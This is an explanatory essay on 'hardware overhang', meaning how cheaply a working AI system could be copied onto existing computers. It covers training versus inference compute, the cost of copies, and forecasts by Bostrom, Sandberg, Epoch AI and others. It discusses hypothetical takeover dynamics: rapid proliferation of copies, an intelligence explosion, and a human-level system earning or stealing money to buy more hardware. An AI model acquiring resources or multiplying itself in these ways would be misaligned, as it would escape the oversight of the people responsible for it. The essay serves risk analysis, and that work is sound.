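# Hardware overhang: how cheaply a working AI system can be multiplied by adding computers

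## What a hardware overhang is

Suppose a company has a program that runs on one computer. If the company owns a thousand more computers of the same kind, it can copy the program onto each of them and have 1,001 copies running by evening. The copying costs almost nothing. Buying that many computers would be expensive, but a company that already owns them only gives up whatever they were doing before.

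People who forecast AI development use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough computers to run many copies of a capable AI system already exist when the system first works. One copy could then become thousands within days. If the first system instead needs nearly every computer its owner can get, only one copy can run, possibly for some time.

### Training a model and running it

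Today's leading AI systems have language models at their core. A language model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the one-off computation that produces the weights. The developer's computers feed a huge quantity of text through the model and adjust the weights a little after each portion, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later stages of training reward other things, such as correct solutions to problems, but the result is still a file of weights. Inference is the computation done each time someone runs the finished model. The model takes in and produces text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the computer has to run through the weights again for every token it generates.

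Engineers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a computer performs per second. The usual unit for hardware is the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022 that performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI work. Because companies own a mixture of chips, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, counting a newer chip with three times the computing power as three. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would take a little over three years to complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP, and a million would take about four months. Real runs take longer because chips never sustain full speed.

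A model is trained once, but inference continues for as long as anyone uses it. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Meta trained the model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100. Making a second copy doesn't require repeating that computation, but running it requires loading the weights into the chips' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so at this precision the weights alone need two chips.

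A copy is a running instance with its own task, and the hardware it needs is its running footprint. Copies can share part of this footprint, because the same chips can use one set of weights in memory to serve a batch of requests at once. They mostly can't share working memory, the stored record of the text each has processed so far, which a commenter under the LessWrong post describes as essentially unique to each copy. This record grows with the text, so a copy answering a short question needs far less hardware than one that has processed a large pile of documents.

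### What extra computers buy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind, or a group of minds, can outdo a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, summarises them. Collective intelligence comes from having more minds at work. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Speed intelligence comes from running the same mind faster. Quality intelligence comes from thinking better, which lets a system do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, however many of them try and however long they take. Bostrom compares this last kind to the difference between humans and other animals.

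The guide uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet to show how adding workers differs from speeding one up. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person, because they would mostly be doing the same search.

Extra computers provide the collective kind of superintelligence, because the owner can load the weights on more machines and run more copies. They also provide speed up to a point, since the owner can spread one copy over more chips. Adding chips doesn't improve the quality of the weights, which takes further training, although a model that spends more computation on a question often gives a better answer. Bostrom thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the others, so a large enough crowd of copies might work out how to build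 a better model, but buying the hardware doesn't guarantee that they would.

### The definition and its opposite

An early use of the term is in Anders Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), about a conference talk he gave with Carl Shulman. (The talk also became a paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010).) They asked whether software or hardware limits AI. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the right program, and by the time somebody finds it, hardware will be far better than a human-level AI requires. The owner can then immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the richest projects can afford to run it, leaving little computing power for a second.

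Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the same thing a "computing overhang". In their scenario, cheap computing power accumulates while the algorithms prove very hard to find. Once someone finds them, AIs spread across the existing machines until they outnumber people.

The most usable definition comes from *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone develops the software. In the opposite situation, AI Impacts says, the software arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to build and such systems stay rare.

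Let H be the hardware that the owners of a new AI system could devote to it when it first works, and let f be the hardware needed to run one copy (its running footprint). The owners can then run about H/f copies. If they have 100,000 H100-equivalents and the footprint is ten, they can run 10,000 copies. If the footprint is 80,000, they can run only one until somebody manufactures more chips, rents them out or finds a way to shrink the footprint. The definition has no threshold for "many", so an overhang is a matter of degree.

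H also depends on which computers are counted. They need not be idle beforehand, since AI Impacts has in mind hardware that owners divert from other uses. H is much larger if we count all the chips in the world than if we count only those that one laboratory could put to work next week, and the second figure is the relevant one for most practical purposes.

*Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's reasons for caring about the size of the fraction. A larger overhang would make for a faster "intelligence explosion", the process in which AI systems improve AI systems. People would have less time to respond and less scope for limiting how much hardware an AI can reach. Small projects, which Bostrom expects to be less careful about safety, would have a better chance of succeeding. He sees one benefit, a higher chance that a single decision-maker ends up in charge.

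### Two meanings of "compute overhang"

Other writing on the subject often uses the phrase in a different sense. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, another LessWrong post, reports that researchers use several definitions and recommends dropping the term or defining it each time. When its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post reasonably calls this concept useless, because with arbitrarily good methods a developer could train a human-level AI on very little hardware, so the statement depends entirely on methods that nobody may ever find.

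One reader replied that something close to it does matter, namely the chance that the field is one or two easy insights away from building such an AI on a much smaller budget than today's largest training runs. The LessWrong wiki similarly defines a computing overhang as a situation where new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that ran 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

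The preferred definition of an overhang in *Taboo "compute overhang"* is the extent to which developers could quickly enlarge the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) uses much the same definition and suggests measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A laboratory that trains with 10^26 FLOP but could quickly move to 10^28 has an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

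This sense usually comes up in debates about pausing AI. Suppose a government caps training runs and later lifts the cap. In one simple model, the laboratories jump straight to where they would have been without the cap. In another, they resume from where they stopped, at the old pace. *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that the truth lies somewhere between the two, at an unknown point. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people who cite overhang against a pause often leave it unclear whether they think the pause would do harm or would help less than it seems.

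A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* objected that much of what people mean by "overhang" concerns inference, which is running a trained model. The reader guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train and could probably run on about eight. The reader also expected the gap to grow. If a developer triples both a model's size and its training text, training takes nine times as much computation, while running the model takes only three times as much per token.

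The post conceded that "overhang" has been used to mean that inference takes little compute compared with training, though less often recently. That gap seemed worth noticing because one training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the weights having a great deal of it. But the post treated the absolute amount of compute needed to run a model as more important than its ratio to training compute. That seems right for outsiders, since someone who steals the weights cares whether eight chips are enough to run the model, and hardly at all whether the developer trained it on ten thousand or a hundred thousand.

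The ratio matters more for the developer, because the training cluster is often the largest block of hardware it has. Overhang can even be absent in one sense and large in the other. A laboratory that has just trained a model on every chip it could obtain has no training overhang, since it can't quickly do a bigger run. But training no longer occupies those chips, and if the model needs little computation to run, the laboratory can fill them with copies. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point against people who had hoped that rapid AI development would keep the world's computers fully occupied and so prevent any sudden jump. A cap on training while chip production continues would tend to enlarge both kinds of overhang, which is perhaps why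 people conflate them in argument.

The term "hardware overhang" originally referred to running copies of a system. Sandberg described this sense in 2010, and the 2024 LessWrong post on extreme overhang prefers the AI Impacts definition because it matches the original use. This sense is also the relevant one for how cheaply a working system can be multiplied. Unused capacity for larger training runs affects what the next model will be like, but the number of copies of the current model depends on the hardware each copy needs to run and the chips available.

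### Where people part

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system's weights are easy to copy, but people disagree about how many copies could run, how much they would get done and who would run them. Some expect that each copy will need little hardware and that many chips will be available, as in the post that estimates more than a million copies could run on a training cluster. Others reply, as a reader did in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, that developers would already have used any spare hardware to improve weaker systems, so little would remain when a capable one arrives. Bostrom thought that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, but how quickly sellers can deliver is uncertain. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports that several leading laboratories said they feared they had secured too little energy,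 too few chips or too little data-centre space. A developer can send one improvement to all the copies at once, which no human organisation can do with its staff, but identical copies may share the same blind spots, and some work can't be split among them. The original developer might run the copies, but it may want to keep the system secret and so can't simply use anybody's machines. Someone else who gets hold of the weights might run them instead.

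## The case that a working program can be multiplied cheaply

The best-known argument that a capable AI system could multiply quickly is on pages 72 to 73 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on how long a machine would take to get from roughly human-level intelligence to something far beyond it. Bostrom uses a schematic equation in which a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", his term for its resistance to improvement. When recalcitrance is low, even a modest effort brings fast gains.

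A project can improve a human-level system by giving it better algorithms, more to learn from, or more hardware. Bostrom thinks it is very hard to predict how difficult improving the algorithms will be. A team that has just spent twenty years finding one method that works might find a better one within a week or get stuck for another twenty years. But he points out that even if the algorithms are hard to improve, the team can still improve the system by buying more computers, which takes money and some logistics but no new ideas about intelligence.

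### More copies, faster copies, better copies

The simplest use of an extra computer is to run a second copy of the program on it, which works for any program. Bostrom contrasts this with human reproduction, in which a brain takes years to grow and each child starts out helpless, with no memory of what its parents learned. A copy of a program starts with everything the original had. The owner of a working program and a thousand spare machines can have a thousand more copies as soon as the files transfer, whereas an employer who wants a thousand more specialists in a rare field may have to wait a decade or two for universities to train them.

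In a note, Bostrom adds that extra copies should help at least with tasks that people can easily divide, and that getting the full benefit would take a good deal of coordination among the copies. He is hopeful about this because he thinks identical programs with a common goal would avoid much of the friction in human organisations, and a billion copies could pool whatever each had learned in the past hour. These were guesses about software that didn't exist when he wrote, but the argument about hardware depends only on the weaker claim that a second copy can do a second job.

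Extra hardware can also speed up a single copy. The owner can move the program to a faster computer, or spread it over more processors if its work can be divided. The gain from adding processors depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time. Suppose nine tenths of a program's running time goes to steps that many processors could do at once, and one tenth to steps that must run in sequence. Ten processors make this program about five times as fast. A thousand make it almost ten times as fast, and no number of processors can exceed a tenfold speedup, because the sequential steps still take the same time.

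Bostrom expects simulated brains to split well across many processors, because a real brain has close to 100 billion slow neurons working at once. He expects the same of important parts of many AI programs, although he says earlier in the book that many of the most useful algorithms in computing don't split well. Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which many chips can share, but the model still produces its tokens one after another.

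He is least sure that more computing power can improve quality. He calls that case "less straightforward" and adds little beyond noting that speed and quality are hard to tell apart in AI systems that don't imitate the brain. For example, a chess program that runs ten times as fast can examine more positions before its clock runs out and so plays better moves. Its opponent couldn't tell whether it had become faster or smarter.

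Bostrom concludes that getting access to more computing power is the only difficulty for the first two kinds of gain, and possibly for the third.

### What a thousand copies would cost

Bostrom assumes that, in the short term, computing power grows roughly in line with spending, so twice the money buys twice the computers, which run twice as many copies. A project can avoid waiting for delivery by renting machines from a cloud company, though it may prefer its own computers if it cares about secrecy. The cost of scaling up by a given factor then depends on how much hardware the first system uses. Bostrom's example is a system that runs on a PC, which its owners could scale up by a factor of thousands for "a mere million dollars". A program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale up, but he gives no figure.

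The arithmetic is easy to write down. Let c be the price of the hardware that one copy needs in order to run. A project that already has one copy running and wants k copies must buy hardware for the other k − 1, so the expansion costs

(k − 1) × c.

Going from one copy to 1,000 takes 999 more machines, which would cost about $1 million for PCs at $1,000 each, in agreement with Bostrom's example, and about $100 billion for machines at $100 million each. The $100 million price is only an illustration, chosen to be plausible for a large supercomputer, and the middle row of the table below is also illustrative.

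| Hardware for one copy | Cost of going to 10 copies | Cost of going to 1,000 copies | Copies after spending a further $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | $1 million | about 1 million |
| $100,000 | $900,000 | $100 million | about 10,000 |
| $100 million | $900 million | $100 billion | 11 |

The formula doesn't include the program's abilities. One system could spread through an economy on a small company's budget while another, equally capable, still needed a national project to run it.

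Renting makes a short burst of work by a thousand copies much easier to afford. If a machine lasts four years and the cloud company charges only for the wear on it, a thousand PCs would cost about $4,800 to rent for a week, and a thousand of the large machines about $480 million. (A real company would also charge for electricity, staff and profit.) Both figures are about two hundred times lower than the purchase price, so the large system is still 100,000 times as expensive as the small one.

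The formula is also too optimistic for the large machines. Bostrom notes that China's Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer when he was writing, drew 17.6 megawatts. A thousand of them would draw 17.6 gigawatts, about as much as seventeen or eighteen large nuclear reactors supply. Nobody could buy a thousand such machines at the price of the first, and no cloud company has that many available to rent. Computing power grows in proportion to spending only while the buyer is small compared with the market. Bostrom himself expects prices to rise once digital minds occupy a large part of the world's computers, and factories to respond by making more.

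However, more efficient code could make copies cheaper, and the first working version of a program is often wasteful. Bostrom suggests this might be especially true of whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain and simulate it closely enough for the simulation to behave as the brain did. If scanning is the hard part and computing power is plentiful, engineers will have had little reason to make the code efficient, and some easy savings may remain. If they can shrink the hardware that each copy needs by a factor of s, the machine they already own runs s copies, and reaching k copies costs (k/s − 1) × c. With a tenfold saving, the cost of a thousand copies on $100 million machines falls from about $100 billion to $9.9 billion. A few companies could pay that, though it is still a very large sum.

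### Whether software or hardware comes last

Bostrom's examples leave open whether the first capable system is more likely to resemble the PC or the supercomputer. Shulman and Sandberg had proposed four years earlier that this depends on which obstacle the developers overcome last.

They started from a forecasting argument, versions of which had been made by several well-known writers on AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The argument is that computers will keep getting cheaper until processing power to match the human brain is inexpensive, and that somebody will write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that. It concludes that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

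Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a powerful computer without knowing what to run on it. Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had helped AI with chess, text processing and computer vision, among other things, and had let researchers use larger datasets. But in many fields the link between hardware and progress was weak, and better software often brought the larger jumps. Sandberg writes in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machines had not become more intelligent on anything like that scale.

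Sandberg's explanation is that more money can't remove the bottleneck in AI research, which depends on rare insights and on experiments that somebody has to design, run and interpret before the next one can begin. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten. If that is right, progress will be slow and uneven, and the decisive idea might come long after the computers are good enough.

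This part of the case is now dated. Much of the later progress in language models has come from larger training runs, so hardware has contributed more than the record up to 2010 suggested. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that record because it covers both possibilities.

If hardware is the last obstacle to a working AI system, the richest project builds one first. Sandberg imagines that system filling the future equivalent of Sequoia, a giant IBM supercomputer, or of Google's servers. Its makers can't run a second copy until they raise as much money again or the price of hardware falls. The system may help improve itself, but only as fast as the supply of hardware grows.

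If software is the last obstacle to a working AI system, computers keep getting cheaper until someone has the missing idea, and by then many copies can run at once. Sandberg assumes that the system's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware, and that more effective intelligence means a bigger and faster intelligence explosion. The first assumption is stronger than anything Bostrom claims, but the argument requires only that more hardware bring substantially more capability.

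Bostrom cites a version of Moore's law in which computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. If this continues, and the software first works d years after the richest project could first afford the hardware for one copy, the same budget buys 2^(d/1.5) copies on the first day. That is one copy with no delay, about ten after five years, about a hundred after ten, about a thousand after fifteen and about a million after thirty.

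If the software is ready as soon as the hardware is, the project gets its hundredth copy ten years after its first, and everyone else has ten years to adjust. If the software arrives ten years late, the project gets all hundred copies at once, even if the total number of machines is the same. In this sense, Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would be gradual and a late one sharp. People who think the software is easy should expect AI to come soon, with barely enough hardware, and to grow at first at about the speed of Moore's law, while those who think it is hard should expect a long wait and then a sudden change. Sandberg adds that it seems hard to argue coherently for an AI breakthrough that is both late and smooth.

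He thought the sharp version would be dangerous. After decades of disappointment, most institutions would have stopped paying attention, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever got there first would gain so much that rivals would be tempted to cut corners. He tentatively suggested three remedies. Governments could prepare institutions for a late surprise, although few people would want to maintain protections against something that seemed unlikely. They could try to slow down Moore's law, though he questioned whether anyone would want to. Or researchers could speed up work on brain emulation, which he thought was more likely to be limited by hardware and so to bring a gentler transition.

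Other people concerned about AI risk later used similar reasoning to argue for building AI as fast as possible. Besides noting that a finished training run leaves its chips free, *If Anyone Builds It* argues that such a race would be suicidal, because nobody is yet close to knowing how to give an AI aims that are safe for people. On that view, having AI arrive gradually would not help if it were still lethal.

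### Numbers for brain emulation

Sandberg later put numbers on the two possibilities for brain emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). The paper treats an emulation as possible once four things are in place: enough computing power, a project with the budget to buy it, a way of scanning a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg gave each a range of possible values, drew from the ranges at random 100,000 times, and recorded for each draw when the first emulation arrived and which of the four requirements was met last. The project's computing budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion.

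He also recorded the overshoot, his term for the number of emulations that $1 million would run on the day the first one works. He picked $1 million because an emulation begins to compete economically with a human worker at about that price. Where hardware is the last obstacle, the overshoot always lies between 0.001 and 1, because the project has only just become able to afford one emulation. For $1 million, a $1 million project would get one emulation, and a $1 billion project would get a thousandth of one.

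If scanning or neuroscience is the last part to be ready, the overshoot has no such ceiling. The results are most concentrated below 1,000, but the upper quarter reaches several billion and the upper tenth reaches 10^16. These high figures deserve very little weight because they come from extrapolating the price of computing for most of a century, and Sandberg's 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans about 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg himself doubts how plausible the extreme scenarios are and says the inputs are largely his own guesses.

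Hardware was the last obstacle overcome in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he replaced his data on past computer prices with another economist's series, hardware came last in 32% and neuroscience in 51%. So the choice between two reasonable price histories changed which obstacle was most likely to come last. This is probably a reason to be less confident about whether a first system will be cheap to copy.

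The model also complicates the 2010 rule about early and late breakthroughs. In its main version, the breakthrough tended to come later when hardware was the last obstacle. This is partly because Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning would start within thirty years, which limits how long the other obstacles are likely to last. It is also because, in some draws, simulating a brain took so much computing that computers became powerful enough only in the very distant future, and even then there was only enough hardware for one copy. A late and smooth arrival is therefore possible if running the system takes an enormous amount of computing or if hardware stops improving. Which obstacle is overcome last still matters, but the date is a useful clue to that only for someone who already thinks that a human-level system would need a modest amount of hardware.

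Sandberg expects plenty of warning if hardware is the last requirement to be met, because researchers would be running emulations of small animals and could see that only the cost of computing kept them from emulating a human. If neuroscience comes last, success could follow a long period in which the field seemed to be making no progress.

A more recent model suggests that the limiting factor could also change partway through, so that an overhang that looks ample when the first system works runs out while its successors are still improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) follows AI software from human-level ability to superintelligence and compares the computing power required at each level with what the available infrastructure can support. Developers can use a system only if the infrastructure can meet its requirement. In the most generous case, with a headroom of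 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software the whole way. With less headroom, a shortage can begin before human-level AI or between it and superintelligence. The shortage may be of electricity, cooling or data centre buildings as well as chips.

### How large the expansion could be

Bostrom writes that once a system has reached human-level intelligence, buying more computing power for it "might easily add several orders of magnitude". Chips designed specially for the program might add one or two more. Building factories and improving the technology would add still more, but normally take years. He therefore thinks hardware will not seriously slow further progress, and that there may well be an overhang.

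He adds in brackets that the estimate depends on how frugal with hardware the project was before it expanded. Suppose a project has a working human-level system and persuades investors to put up $10 billion. If it spent $1 million on the computers running its first system, it can now run about 10,000 times as many copies, an increase of four orders of magnitude. If it already had $5 billion of computers running one copy, it can run three copies in total. The number of copies can easily grow by several orders of magnitude only if the first system runs on hardware that cost less than about a thousandth of what people would be willing to spend on it once they had seen it work.

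Bostrom wrote before large language models, and he doesn't distinguish the computers a project uses to develop its system from those that one finished copy runs on. For a trained model the two numbers can differ greatly. One guess is that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and could run on about eight. A laboratory in that position can run a great many copies on its training chips without buying more, although Bostrom's wording implies that it has little room to grow because it used so much hardware. Forecasts of millions of copies start from this gap between training and running. Low hardware use still matters, but for running each copy rather than for development, and a developer could lose this advantage by building models that take far more computation to run.

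## The case that the first capable system will already use most of the hardware it can get

A developer can expand cheaply only if it reaches human-level ability while using a small part of the hardware it could buy. Some of Bostrom's first readers doubted this would happen. In October 2014, the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* discussed his chapter on the speed of the transition, and one participant thought it would be "somewhat surprising" for a project not to be using a lot of hardware already if hardware is cheap, helps, and can partly replace good software.

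The same participant applied this reasoning to Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level system could become much more capable by reading the internet at high speed. If a program gains from reading, the participant argued, its developers will have made it read long before it reaches human level, because that is how they improve the weaker versions. This part of the objection has held up well. Developers train language models on a large share of the internet's public text, and did so when the models still made elementary mistakes.

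Developers generally reach a human-level system by using whatever helps, starting with whatever is cheapest. Something useful would be left unused only if they couldn't afford it earlier or couldn't yet make use of it.

Another participant considered both possibilities. A program below some threshold of ability may be unable to read at all, so its developers gain nothing from the internet until it crosses the threshold. Hardware might work the same way if the right algorithm is so different from earlier ones that no amount of computing power would have made those work. The participant admitted that someone would then have to explain why ability should jump. Language models offer little support for such a jump, because larger training runs improved weak models too, which is why developers kept buying hardware for them.

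The explanation about money is stronger. A human-level system can earn money for its owners, or steal it, so they might suddenly be able to buy hardware they couldn't afford a week earlier. The participant thought this would matter to nine people in a basement, but not to a government effort like the Manhattan Project. Spending since then suggests that large companies can also be short of money before their systems prove themselves. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing by a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. If Anthropic had unexpectedly built a human-level system in 2023, it could have bought far more hardware once investors saw the system work. It has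 much less room to expand now, since another increase of the same proportion would take its spending above $3 trillion a year. Epoch AI also says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so money isn't the only limit.

On page 77 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concedes that the first human-level system may come from a large project using costly supercomputers. Such a project couldn't expand a thousandfold for a million dollars.

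According to another reply in the 2014 discussion, a system that already uses the available hardware could still go well beyond human level once its thinking improves. Such a system may first match a human overall by using vast hardware and wide reading to make up for poor thinking. When its developers bring its thinking up to human quality, it will still have the advantages of its hardware and reading.

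### Hardware in use and hardware used up

The objection weakens the idea of an overhang less than it seems to, because hardware can count towards one even if it was already in use. Besides the chips that training leaves free, a developer can use the chips that serve an older model to customers, which can run the new model as soon as the developer loads its weights.

In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), which simulates the effects of AI automation, a planner divides one stock of computing power between training larger models and running more instances of existing ones. More training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more instances provide more digital workers for those tasks. Even when the whole stock is always in use, the planner can move a large part of it from training to running instances.

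So full use of H rules out an overhang only if f, the running footprint, is also large. The case for scarcity depends on developers being able to turn hardware into ability when the system runs, not only when they train it. In 2014 the familiar examples were game-playing programs that used more hardware to search through more moves. Developers can now do this with language models in several ways.

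### Buying ability when the model runs

The simplest way is to ask a model the same question many times and keep the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts, and almost certainly will in ten thousand. Repeated attempts only help if somebody can recognise the right answer and the model has some chance of producing it. A model can also use more computation through chain of thought, in which it generates more tokens by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Some systems search, exploring several possible continuations before choosing one.

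In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much training these methods can replace. In one experiment, they trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how many positions each program examined before it moved. At low levels of play, using about forty times as much computation per move made up for a tenfold cut in training. This tradeoff disappeared as the programs approached perfect play.

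They also used published results on language, coding and mathematics. Their estimates compare two equally capable systems, one of which had less training but does more computation on each task.

| Kind of task | Cut in training computation | Increase in computation per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or very specific skills | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
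| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks on the answers, where many attempts can run in parallel | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

They had seen the exchange in the bottom row only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs. They also doubted that developers could get the full savings from several methods at once, since methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other. For most work, they expected combined methods to save at most two or three orders of magnitude.

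*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) applies these figures to laws that set extra rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, 10^25 FLOP in the European Union. A developer could avoid the rules by using less computation to train a model and more each time it runs. According to the paper, increasing inference computation by two to three orders of magnitude usually reduces the training computation needed by about two orders, and for mathematics and coding an increase of five to six orders reduces it by three to four. The ranges come from the 2023 study, which was more cautious about where they apply. But the 2025 paper also includes a coding benchmark in which a thousandfold increase in inference improved performance as much as a more than hundredfold increase in training.

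Their worked example gives an estimate of how much hardware a system needs to run. As the earlier example of tripling a model's size implied, the compute needed to run a model usually grows roughly as the square root of the compute used to train it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally takes about 10^11 FLOP to run, and one trained with 10^26 FLOP takes about 10^12. In the worked example, the smaller model uses 10^15 FLOP instead and matches the larger one's performance, so it needs a thousand times as much compute to do the same work. If the larger model needed eight chips, the smaller would need 8,000 to work at the same pace.

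That figure is only a rough guide. Pistillo and Villalobos count the step from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, but it is four. It is three only if measured from the larger model's 10^12, which is the kind of comparison the 2023 study makes. Elsewhere they measure from the smaller model's normal compute use, which would make the penalty about a hundredfold. Either way, one copy uses a lot of hardware.

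More recent evidence comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. It looks at reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought. To get 70% on a set of difficult science questions, one model needed 1.6 million tokens, while a model trained with ten times as much computation needed 111,300. The smaller model therefore used about 14 times as many tokens, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI gives 1.4). Each of its tokens probably takes less computation to produce, so it would need less than 14 times the computation to answer the questions. MIRI also notes that there are limits to how far extra computation at inference can replace training computation.

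Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that a developer could reach human-level AI with much less training by using more computation to run the system. This is the best version of the case for scarcity. A developer that can't afford a larger training run, or doesn't want to wait for one, can use its chips to make one system think longer, and the first system to reach human level may then need a very large amount of hardware. Bostrom's supercomputer is a reasonable picture of that system, even though its weights might fit on a portable drive.

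### How long the first copy would stay expensive

Whether developers take this route depends partly on how often they expect to use the model. Let T be the computation for training, i the computation for each use and n the number of uses, so that the total is T + n × i. Suppose, for simplicity, that a tenfold cut in either T or i always requires a tenfold rise in the other. Ability then depends on T × i, and the total is lowest when

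T = n × i,

which means spending as much on training as on all the uses together. With a hundred times as many uses, the best choice is ten times as much training and a tenth as much computation per use. The real exchange rates are less even, but the direction is the same. A company with millions of customers wants a model that is cheap to run, while a laboratory that wants the answers to a few hard questions doesn't mind an expensive one.

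Villalobos and Atkinson reached this conclusion in 2023. They expected widely available models to use little inference, while companies also had much more capable versions that used too much inference to offer at scale. Companies could still use these expensive versions internally, for example to speed up their own AI research. If Villalobos and Atkinson are right, human-level work would probably appear first inside a laboratory, from a system too expensive to copy many times.

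But the same trade-off also works in the other direction. By spending ten to a hundred times as much on training, a developer can usually cut the cost of each use by a factor of at least ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes one way, which is to train a smaller model on more text than would be most economical for training alone. The result can match a larger model in quality, and each token costs less in proportion to the reduction in size. Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit of this method at about a fivefold cut in running costs for sixteen times as much training. Another method, pruning, removes the least important weights and retrains the rest. Removing a fifth of the weights in each round until only a tenth remain takes about four and a half times as much training computation, and makes the model about ten times cheaper to run. (The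 pruning results came from image models, so they may not carry over.)

A larger successor can also make long thinking unnecessary. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4, trained with roughly a hundred times as much computation, in 2023. If the first human-level system made up for a hundredfold shortfall in training by thinking longer, the next generation might do the same work without the extra thinking, using perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation. The early scarcity would then last roughly until the next model arrived.

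Better software could shorten it further. One participant in the 2014 discussion expected engineers to make a first working system about a thousand times more efficient within two years, based on experience with databases and similar programs. Another asked why they wouldn't have done this before the system reached human level. This is the "already used" objection again, but it is only partly convincing here because engineers tend to get a program working before they make it fast.

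Developers have also been slow to adopt other cheap improvements. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some changes made after training improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, at less than 1% of the cost. Villalobos and Atkinson noted that GPT-3 and other models of its generation used neither chain of thought nor search. If developers always adopted improvements as soon as they existed, fewer such gains would have been left to find.

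Recent figures suggest that each copy of an AI system is taking less computing power to run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That implies each unit of computing power now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work. Developers may use some of the gain to make each agent think for longer, in which case the computing power needed to run the strongest systems won't fall by as much.

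### Racing to prevent an overhang

Some people concerned about AI risk have argued for racing to build AI, and their argument depends on computing hardware being scarce when each new system arrives. If the most capable systems always need nearly all the world's hardware, only a few copies of each new one can run at first, and people have time to adapt. Waiting lets computers accumulate, so a late breakthrough would cause more abrupt change than an early one, as Shulman and Sandberg argued.

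Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, that a system that starts out scarce may not stay scarce. They imagine an AI that takes up a significant share of the world's computing power and is smart enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. A thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people, could follow fairly soon. They think AI could become much more efficient, because a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city, while a human body uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

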